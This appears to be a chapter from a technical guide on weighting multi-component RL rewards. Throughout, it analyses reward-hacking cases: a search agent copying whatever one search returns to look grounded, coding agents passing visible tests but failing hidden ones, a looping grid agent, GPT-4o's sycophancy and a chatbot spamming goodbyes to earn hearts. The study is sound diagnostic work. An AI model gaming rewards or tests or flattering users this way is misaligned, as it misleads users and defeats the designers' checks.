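*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a failure with more components. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, and its reward was the sum of five components. The main one was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The second, for grounding, checked whether the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three were penalties for the number of searches, repetitive searches and badly formed search commands.

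At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to about 19.9%. Training broke down at step 1,302 as outputs ran into the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, training broke down again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit wasn't the underlying cause.

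Verma attributes the drop to the agent learning to search a lot and look diligent. But at step 1,000 the agent was making only about one search per question and had a grounding score of about 88%, which suggests a simpler explanation. A single search keeps the penalties for cost and repetition low, and an answer copied from whatever it returns will look grounded even if it is wrong.

Verma argues that changing the weights wouldn't have helped, because it only "moves the exact hack around". In a sum, every component adds to the reward whether or not the answer is correct, so a wrong answer can always get some of the points for good behaviour.

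Taken literally, this claim is too strong. Let $A$ be the weighted total of the four behavioural components, and suppose it ranges from −0.3 to 0.4. A completely correct answer with the worst behaviour earns 0.7, while a completely wrong one with the best behaviour earns 0.4. Whenever the range of $A$ is less than 1, every fully correct answer scores higher than every fully wrong one. The designer can always make the range that small by shrinking the four weights.

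A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the agent can't simply choose to be correct. On a question where all its sampled answers have the same F1, behaviour alone determines which ones training favours. With GRPO's normalization, this is true however small the four weights are. When answers are partly correct, training can also favour one with a slightly lower F1, because a small gain in F1 can add less reward than tidier behaviour.

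A proper test would multiply all four behavioural weights by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 0, and train several seeds at each setting past step 1,416. If Verma is right, exact match should fall while the reward rises at every positive setting, probably with different behaviour each time. The claim would be false if exact match reliably held up at even one of those settings.

Verma reports no such sweep in the chapters on the collapse and its repair, but two other experiments there in effect test additional weight settings. When Verma removed all four behavioural components, the agent made large numbers of useless searches and training collapsed by about step 600. Another run multiplied the behavioural total by a constant, which is algebraically the same as rescaling all four weights. Verma ranks that run the worst of four variations on the reward and training setup. These results support the argument,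 but they don't rule out that other weights would work well.

A later run with the plain sum got worse over time but didn't collapse, so the reward may explain the falling accuracy better than it explains the breakdown at step 1,302.

### What the gate did for the search agent

Verma's repair was to multiply the behavioural total by a gate that opens gradually as F1 rises:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

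The gate $F_1\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Some made-up scores show the effect.

| Answer | F1 | Behaviour $A$ | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but tidy | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partly right but untidy | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Right and tidy | 1 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

The plain sum scores the tidy wrong answer higher than the partly right one, and the gated reward reverses that order. A smooth gate also gives partly right answers some credit for behaving well, while an all-or-nothing threshold would give them none.

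Gates create new problems. If a model almost never succeeds, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing about behaviour, so Verma recommends some preliminary training or partial credit first. Gating also removes penalties from wrong answers, so in this formula an agent that makes a dozen pointless searches and then gets the answer wrong isn't penalised for the searches. For web agents, Verma later advises leaving penalties for unsafe actions, invalid commands and loops outside the gate. And because a gate makes every other reward depend on the correctness check, an agent gains more reward by fooling that check.

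The gated agent's results are uncertain. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped and that removing the gate made the agent worse. But the best version also used Clip-Cov, a change to the training algorithm that keeps the model from losing variety in its outputs. Two evaluations of that version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average exact-match scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma treats the discrepancy as unresolved. Only the higher score exceeds the ungated agent's 26.8% at step 500.

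In a separate comparison across six datasets, Verma's agent averaged 28.2%, while Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters, averaged 33.9%. Verma's agent scored higher on two of the six. The version with the gate and Clip-Cov ranked best of its family in both of the larger evaluations, so the evidence for gating comes from comparisons within this project, not from the absolute scores.

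Verma also tried normalizing the five components separately, as GDPO does, but none of the four versions beat the gated reward. One likely reason is that putting the components on an equal scale gives correctness no more influence than any of the other four.

### When emphasizing a quality makes it worse

A sweep can also produce results that no one could predict by working out the best policy. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts. Three components, each scored from 0 to 1, measured syntax (how well the flowchart follows the rules of the notation), readability (based on its size and complexity) and faithfulness (based on its similarity to a reference flowchart). An invalid flowchart earned −1.

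One reward weighted the three components equally. Each of the others gave one component a weight of 3/5 and the remaining two 1/5 each. All the models in this table had first learned from example flowcharts. The scores are averages over valid outputs, and the last column gives the number of valid outputs out of 105.

| Model | Emphasis | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
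| Llama 3.1 8B | Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Faithfulness | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Equal | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
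| Qwen 2.5 14B | Faithfulness | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

For Llama, the equal weights did significantly better in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the ninth. Emphasizing syntax produced by far the worst syntax. Qwen's results were mixed. Emphasizing readability improved both readability and faithfulness but worsened syntax, while emphasizing faithfulness slightly reduced faithfulness.

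Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weights are the most robust default. Scoring each model with the reward that another model trained on helps check this conclusion. The next table gives these scores, calculated from the published averages with −1 for every invalid flowchart. "Specialist" means the model that trained on the reward in that row.

| Reward emphasizes | Llama specialist | Llama equal | Qwen specialist | Qwen equal |
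|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Readability | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness | −0.40 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

In five of the six cases, the equal-weight model scores higher than the specialist on the specialist's own reward. A better policy for the syntax-heavy reward existed, but training on that reward failed to find it. So the result isn't evidence that valuing syntax more highly is a mistake. These scores come from the 105 test descriptions rather than the training data, but the gaps for Llama are too wide for this difference to explain easily.

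Rombach and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight on one component makes the ranking of outputs depend mostly on that component. If the four outputs sampled for a description hardly differ on it, the signal is mostly noise. This is plausible, but chance may matter just as much.

They ran the equal-weight reward through two mathematically identical implementations. Starting from the Llama that had learned from examples, the two runs scored 0.926 and 0.869 for syntax. Starting from the Llama that hadn't, they scored 0.664 and 0.839. The run that scored 0.664 had a readability of 0.885 and a faithfulness of 0.546, almost exactly the scores of the failed syntax-heavy run in the table. These two runs probably failed in the same way despite their different weights. The run that scored 0.839 used the same equal weights and starting model but did not fail this way.

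From that starting model, the faithfulness-heavy reward also beat the 0.664 run on all three qualities. The study's significance tests compare flowcharts and treat each trained model as fixed, so they don't measure how often a given weighting leads to the trap. Three or four more seeds for the equal and syntax-heavy rewards would be far more informative than another set of weights.

When the researchers removed the penalty for invalid flowcharts and kept the weights equal, Qwen's average readability score rose to 0.964 and its average syntax score fell to 0.750. The standard deviation of the syntax score across descriptions was only 0.002, because the model drew nearly the same small flowchart for every process. Designers should therefore also check how much scores vary between prompts, since an average can look acceptable when the model is ignoring its input.

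All of these scores are parts of the reward. Without an outside measure, such as whether an analyst could use the flowcharts, the study can show that training went wrong but not whether any of the rewards was a good proxy.

### Rewarding a step toward the goal

Designers often reward useful steps because the final goal is reached too rarely to learn from. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state environment to show how badly this can go. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state gives −1, and the terminal state gives a large reward $M$. In the common state, each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the instrumental state, the agent can move to the terminal state or stay where it is. After the terminal state, it always returns to the common state.

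An agent that always moves on earns $M - 1$ per cycle, and a cycle takes $1/\epsilon + 2$ steps on average. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it earns 99 per 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result.

Now suppose the proxy pays $b$ in the instrumental state instead of −1. Staying there forever earns $b$ per step, and always moving on earns $(M+b)/(1/\epsilon+2)$. Staying is better when

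$$b > \frac{\epsilon M}{1+\epsilon}$$

which is about 0.99 in this example.

| Proxy reward $b$ | Proxy per step, moving on | Proxy per step, staying | True reward per step of the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (true value) | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | −1 |

A reward for the instrumental state worth 1% of the final goal is enough to turn the best possible outcome into the worst, because the agent reaches that state and never leaves.

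Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about this environment. They describe the proxy as mixing the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the future reward a person would expect from that state. However small the share of value, the agent ends up with −1 per step if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 2% is enough.

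A sweep over $b$ would show a sudden jump and full recovery below 0.99, so the designer would probably diagnose misweighting and choose, say, 0.5. That weight would work on the current task, but if the terminal state became ten times harder to reach, with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the limit on $b$ would drop to about 0.1 and a weight of 0.5 would fail badly.

A more robust fix is to give the bonus when the agent arrives, rather than for every step it stays. In this environment, the agent can then earn the bonus again only by completing the cycle. In environments where an agent can easily leave and return, the designer would have to limit the bonus further.

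The problem is harder to detect when the reward is learned from human choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A common reward-learning method assumes that people choose only for the immediate reward, so it would infer that this person enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and choose according to long-term value, the method learns each state's value, plus a constant, instead of its reward. In the three-state environment, training on the learned reward leads to the worst outcome whenever $M$ is slightly above 1 and $\epsilon$ is small.

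When a single learned reward covers both the means and the end, there is no separate bonus to turn down. A designer who combined it with rewards for brevity and format could vary all three weights without finding the fault. Comparing the learned reward's scores with people's judgments of whole runs would be more useful, since it would score an agent stuck halfway far higher than any person would.

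The theorems about ruinous outcomes cover only this small environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in tasks where the agent can't reach the most rewarding states often and can linger in states that are useful but not rewarding in themselves. One such task could be a support assistant's job, if the assistant gets a small reward for each clarifying question and a large one for each solved problem. If problems take long enough to solve, it would get more reward by asking questions forever.

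## Whether a diagnosis holds for stronger models and longer training

Designers often run weight sweeps on small models with short training because full-size runs cost too much. The results can mislead them because a stronger optimizer may reach policies that the weaker one never found, and each new policy can create new switching points.

When the assistant's reward was correctness plus $w$ times brevity, the outside measure for the original three policies stayed at 0.75 or above until $w$ reached 1. Suppose a larger model also finds policy 5, which gives very short answers phrased so that the correctness checker accepts many wrong ones. Policy 5 scores 0.60 for correctness, 0.80 for brevity and 0.20 on the outside measure.

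| Brevity weight | Smaller model's best policy | Outside measure | Larger model's best policy | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 1.6 | 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 |

Policy 5 earns more reward than policy 2 whenever $w$ is above 0.5, so a weight of 0.9 is safe for the smaller model but very bad for the larger one. A sweep on the smaller model would not reveal this, no matter how many weights it included.

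A wider choice of policies never lowers the best achievable proxy return, but it can raise or lower the outside measure. If the larger model had learned to write short, correct answers, it would have been safer than the smaller one. We therefore can't tell from theory whether stronger models do more harm at the same reward weights.

### Nine flawed rewards and larger agents

Pan and colleagues tested this with their nine flawed rewards, in four simulations. In one, a few autonomous cars share a road with human-like drivers. In another, a policymaker tightens or loosens pandemic restrictions each day. The others are the Atari shooting game Riverraid and a controller that gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each reward, they varied the number of parameters in the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, trained the agent on the proxy and measured the true reward.

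| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward fell with size? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Narrow scope | Yes | Yes |
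| Pandemic | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces financial cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden change occurred on a road where cars merge onto a highway. Smaller networks let the autonomous cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Only the larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp, the exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues later saw.

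In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The proxy ignored political cost, though people might well resent strict rules when hospitals look empty. The glucose agents changed more gradually, with larger ones reducing health risk but using more insulin. The extra insulin prevented too few emergency visits to pay for itself. Pan and colleagues priced a visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so breaking even required preventing at least one visit per 4,200 units or so.

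With the penalty for shooting, larger Riverraid agents steered more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points, although a few agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

One of the four misweighted proxies led to misalignment, as did three of the four that used a wrong measure and the only one with a narrow scope. These counts don't show that misweighting is the mildest kind of flaw, because Pan and colleagues tested each misweighting at only one set of weights. A smaller acceleration penalty might have crossed a switching point.

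The number of harmful misweightings also depends on what "stronger" means. The table covers network size, and by that measure the misweighted Riverraid reward looks harmless. But when Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Including that result, two of the four misweightings did harm.

They also varied the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infections in the pandemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect.

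A high correlation between proxy and true reward gave little protection against reward hacking. The correlation was positive in most cases where hacking occurred, and it was still high after training, though lower than at the start. Only the merge reward based on average speed had a negative correlation.

### What larger language models do

The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early study of learned rewards, reported that larger policies over-optimized about as much as smaller ones, measured by the gap between the proxy score and the score from a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment.

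In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. A second version also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for visual evidence. A much larger model then judged how often the outputs showed reward hacking.

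| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under all three rewards, whereas hacking usually increased with model size in Pan and colleagues' simulations. The order of the rewards also stayed the same, so a designer who blamed the evidence check after testing the 2B model would have been right about the 32B model, although the differences are only 2 to 4 percentage points.

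Using a larger model did not by itself fix the worst reward, the form-only one. The judge rated the 32B model trained with it below the starting model in 54.9% of comparisons.

The comparison between training algorithms transferred less well to larger models. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. With an algorithm called DAPO, the hacking rate was 67.2% at 2B but 45.5% at 8B. With GRPO, it stayed between 48% and 53%, so GRPO was clearly safer at the smallest size but had no advantage at 8B.

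Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found less benefit from model size. They used small grid puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designer wanted. In one puzzle, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single rewarded tile instead of completing laps, even without training. When they trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, that reward rose but the hidden score didn't improve, and sometimes fell. They think the models were competent enough at the start to settle on a rewarding habit before finding the safe policy. They ran fewer seeds at 14 billion parameters, so the evidence is weakest at that size.

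One explanation for the mixed results is that extra ability helps a model earn reward by solving problems as well as by hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this with experiments on models that hack, go back to solving problems properly, and later return to hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker solver, still did. The researchers also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and lowering the limit from 50 to 10 brought the hacking back sooner in both models.

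A stronger model may therefore look safer on a fixed set of tasks and lose that advantage when developers give it harder ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared five recent models and found that most hacked more as tasks got harder. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) saw something similar with coding agents in *SpecBench*. They gave each agent visible tests of individual features, such as joining or grouping database tables, and held back tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. But the largest gap rose from 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines to 100 points on those over 25,000. Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably close the gap, though they were writing code rather than training on a reward.

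### When the trouble starts

A weight can also look safe because the run ended too early. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, models stopped hacking for a while and then started again, so a designer who ended a sweep during the honest phase would have seen well-behaved models.

Stronger models may just exploit a flawed reward sooner than weaker ones. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner than models that didn't, but both ended up close to the maximum. A comparison early in training would have shown a big difference in safety that almost disappeared later.

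In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when hacking began in 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hacked. Models that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach that point earlier. For the same starting model, the onset changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt.

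The onset of hacking also varied a lot between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset in five others with the same settings, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. If hacking begins at step 300 with one weight and step 350 with another, the difference may therefore be due to variation between runs rather than the change in weight.

### When one component's limit depends on another

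Longer training also changes how much of each component a given weight produces. In a combined reward, the level at which more of one component stops helping can depend on the levels of the others. Suppose an assistant scores $x$ for friendliness and $y$ for detail, and the outside measure is

$$T = 2x + 2y - x^2 - y^2 - xy$$

The last term accounts for the fact that both qualities make answers longer, so a lot of both is tiresome. For a fixed $y$, the measure peaks at $x = 1 - y/2$. With no detail, friendliness helps until it reaches 1, and the same is true of detail with no friendliness. But setting both to 1 gives $T = 1$, the same as setting one to 1 and the other to 0. The best combination is 2/3 of each, which gives $T \approx 1.33$.

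Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for this effect in GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. Their outside measure was an average of other automatic scores of text quality and variety.

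They first trained on each reward alone, with five seeds and no KL penalty. In both cases the outside measure rose and then fell, and they call the turning point a proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the outside measure as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at different reward levels from the two separate proxy points.

None of those runs had trained on both rewards, so the peak was only a prediction. To test it, new models were trained to reach target scores instead of maximizing a fixed sum. In the best version, a component's weight rises while its score is below the target and falls, if necessary below zero, once the score is above it. Targets from the joint peak worked better than those from the separate proxy points. Moving the targets up or down by 10% made the results worse.

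How well fixed weights worked also depended on the length of training. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the best fixed weights from ten runs of 128,000 steps, then trained three times as long with three seeds. The outside measure declined less with the target-based method than with the fixed weights. A designer should therefore record both the weights and the component levels at which the outside measure starts to fall, because the same weights can push a component past that level later in training.

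The experiment used one small model, two rewards and no human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method with a learned reward model, repeating the search several times and keeping the most conservative target. It used only one reward model, so it couldn't test whether one component's limit depends on another.

### Tuning a reward to its test conditions

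Weights can overfit to the conditions in which the designer chose them, even when model size stays the same. Knox and colleagues warn that trial-and-error tuning, which all eight of the self-driving teams they heard from had used, may produce a reward that works only with the algorithm and training time used for tuning. They suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, and so use the reward in conditions they haven't tested.

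Booth and colleagues tested the problem in a small grid world where an agent has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward assigns a number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so it is a weighted sum of four components. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 sets of weights and ranked the sets by the true score over all of training.

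They then changed one setting and ranked the weights again. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.11 for two learning rates and ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 for three discount factors. At 0.11, two sets of weights keep their order only about 56% of the time. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, the highest tau for any pair of algorithms was 0.25.

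One reward gave −1 in every state except "neither hungry nor thirsty", which earned 0.1. Over 1,000 trials, its average true score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

The low correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Averages over ten agents are noisy, so the rankings would change even if the setting had no effect. The discount factor can change which policy is best, not just how well the agent learns it. The score also covers all of training, so it favours rewards that agents learn from quickly. But the repeated trials show that some of the reversals are real.

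Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for this task. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Of these 22, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Of all 30 submitted rewards, 25 made the correct behavior optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One failed reward gave the agent points for not being thirsty, so when the food was far away, the agent scored higher by staying near the water.

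### When tuning is legitimate

Few people object to tuning learning rates by trial and error, and tuning reward weights this way is just as acceptable if the designer treats them as a training setting and judges the result by something other than the weighted reward. Knox and colleagues accept tuning for extra rewards that serve only to guide learning. They also accept changing the main reward when the designer has learned something new about the goal from an agent's behaviour. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the real problem and one to help the algorithm learn.

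This is another reason to fix the outside measure before the first run of a weight sweep, since a measure the designer keeps changing becomes one more thing to tune.

The designer also has to test the chosen weights under new conditions. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Training again with new seeds removes this bias, but it doesn't test whether the weights work under other conditions. That requires at least a longer run and some harder tasks, and preferably a second learning rate.

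### Repeating a sweep across sizes and checkpoints

Instead of repeating the whole sweep at every model size, the designer can often test just three weights: the current one, a lower one that seemed to fix the problem, and one close to where the outside measure began to fall. With three model sizes and three seeds, that makes 27 runs. Saving each model at 100, 200, 400 and 800 steps adds evaluations but no training. The last checkpoint should be well past the planned stopping point.

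A checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't always equivalent to the final model of a short run. If the learning rate falls to zero by the end of training, the model at step 400 of 800 has had larger recent updates than one that finished at step 400, so the designer should compare checkpoints from the same schedule.

At each checkpoint, the designer records every component and the outside measure, and compares the model with its starting version. A larger model usually starts out better, so its raw score can stay above a smaller model's even while training makes it worse. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) similarly checks repeatedly during training whether a trusted reward keeps rising along with a proxy built from length, repetition and relevance.

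The designer then plots the outside measure against the weight, with a separate line for each model size and checkpoint. If the measure starts to fall at about the same weight on every line, the diagnosis holds for the sizes and checkpoints tested. If the fall begins at 1.0 for the smallest model, 0.8 for the next and 0.6 for the largest, the safe range is shrinking, and the full-size model probably needs a weight well below 0.6. Agreement between the lines is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sudden changes Pan and colleagues found came with little warning.

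It is risky to match runs from different methods by their KL divergence from the starting model. The summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than picking the best of several outputs does, for the same amount of optimization. The designer should also repeat at least one comparison on the model that will go through full training, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that different reward models work best for different language models.

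If the outside measure is too expensive to use on every large model, the designer can compare each large model's actions with those of a smaller, trusted model and investigate large differences. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors that do this on five of their flawed rewards. They measured how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one reward, so a lack of warnings does not remove the need for the outside measure.

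Deng and colleagues built a simulator that can be used to choose which large runs to do first. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It draws a batch of outcomes, updates the probabilities using patterns learned from real runs, and repeats. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3% across eight training setups not used in the fitting.

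Those setups differed in things like problem order and learning rate, not reward weights. To use the simulator for a sweep, a designer would have to include several weight settings in the small runs, then check the simulator's predictions against a few large runs. The simulator also needs the same pool of prompts. It can predict only the kinds of hacking that appeared in the runs it was trained on, so it can't predict an exploit that only the larger model can find.

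## Diagnosing reward mixtures in deployed products

Developers of a deployed product usually have to work backwards from a finished system that differs from the previous one in several ways. They may need a fix within days, and outsiders learn only what the company publishes or an employee leaks. Three cases are documented well enough to examine: a ChatGPT model that flattered its users, later ChatGPT models that kept mentioning goblins, and a Facebook formula that gave an angry reaction more weight than a like. In each case, company staff traced the problem at least partly to one component of a combined score.

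### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI saw memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

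Adding a reward component can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's written weight doesn't change. OpenAI didn't name its training algorithm, so this example assumes GRPO. Suppose the primary reward supplies 70% of the variance in total reward between answers to a prompt. If the designer adds an uncorrelated component with 64% as much variance as the old total, the primary reward's share falls to 0.70/1.64, or 43%.

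Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they could still have done harm, as high brevity and approval weights did in the earlier two-answer example. For instance, better memory might have let the model tailor its flattery to the user and so get a higher thumbs reward.

OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or a sweep over them. It compared the old model only with a new one containing all the changes, which gives strong evidence that the update made the model sycophantic but weak evidence that the thumbs reward was the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", which seems right.

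The tests before launch also lacked a good measure that was independent of the training reward. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at signals such as their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on them, so part of this test just measured the training reward again. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it.

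### A sweep to test OpenAI's explanation

To test the explanation, OpenAI could start every run from the checkpoint it used for the April update and switch the thumbs reward, the memory changes and the newer data on or off independently. Running each of the eight combinations with three seeds would take 24 runs.

Let $Y_{11}$ be the rate of sycophantic answers with both the thumbs reward and the memory changes, $Y_{10}$ the rate with only the thumbs reward, $Y_{01}$ the rate with only the memory changes and $Y_{00}$ the rate with neither. The interaction between the two changes is

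$$(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

If the rates were 30%, 13%, 12% and 10%, the interaction would be 15 percentage points. Neither change would look alarming alone, since they would add only 3 and 2 points. If runs with identical settings differ by a standard deviation of 3 points, the 24 runs would be enough to estimate the interaction to within about 5 points. An effect of 15 points would be easy to detect, but one of 4 might be missed.

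A few more settings would help explain how the thumbs reward does its damage, if it does.

| Extra setting | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Thumbs weight at 1/4, 1/2 and 2 times its launch value | Whether sycophancy rises steadily with the weight or jumps |
| Launch mixture, with the primary weight raised until that reward regains its old share of the signal | Whether restoring the primary reward's influence is enough |
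| Launch mixture, with thumbs scores shuffled among the answers to each prompt | Whether diluting the primary reward is enough to cause harm |

The shuffled scores have the same spread as the real ones but aren't higher for responses that agree with the user. If they also make the model sycophantic, diluting the primary reward is enough to cause sycophancy. If only the real scores do, the problem is what users reward, and cleaning up the ratings might work better than raising the primary weight.

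The outside measure of sycophancy must not depend on whether users are pleased. One option is to ask each question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the model agrees both times. Human raters could also judge longer, emotional conversations, with the model's memory on and off, without knowing which model they are reading.

This would require a lot of compute. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that one run on a 70-billion-parameter model at Meta took one to two days on 256 H100 GPUs. At that rate, the 24 main runs would take 24 to 48 days on the same GPUs.

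### Meta's sweep of a user-feedback reward

Han and colleagues ran a much smaller sweep on a similar reward. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one in a thousand messages. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

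| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so in every turn, including to users who typed gibberish.

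Han and colleagues saw reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3. But about 60% of the increase in goodbyes was already present at 0.1, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The lower weight probably produced a milder form of the same problem.

The effect on hearts is also less certain at 0.1. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and it is probably too narrow. It treats every prompt as independent, but Han and colleagues assigned whole users to each version, and one user's prompts are likely to resemble one another. This matters less for the 28% increase because it is so much larger.

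More surprisingly, helpfulness fell even though the heart and helpfulness rewards were positively correlated. By the covariance formula, raising the weight on hearts should have improved helpfulness, at least at first. But each reward scored its own set of prompts, so the model was not trained on a weighted sum of the rewards for every answer. The total emphasis was fixed, so more weight on hearts left less for learning to be helpful, and Han and colleagues attribute the drop to this tradeoff.

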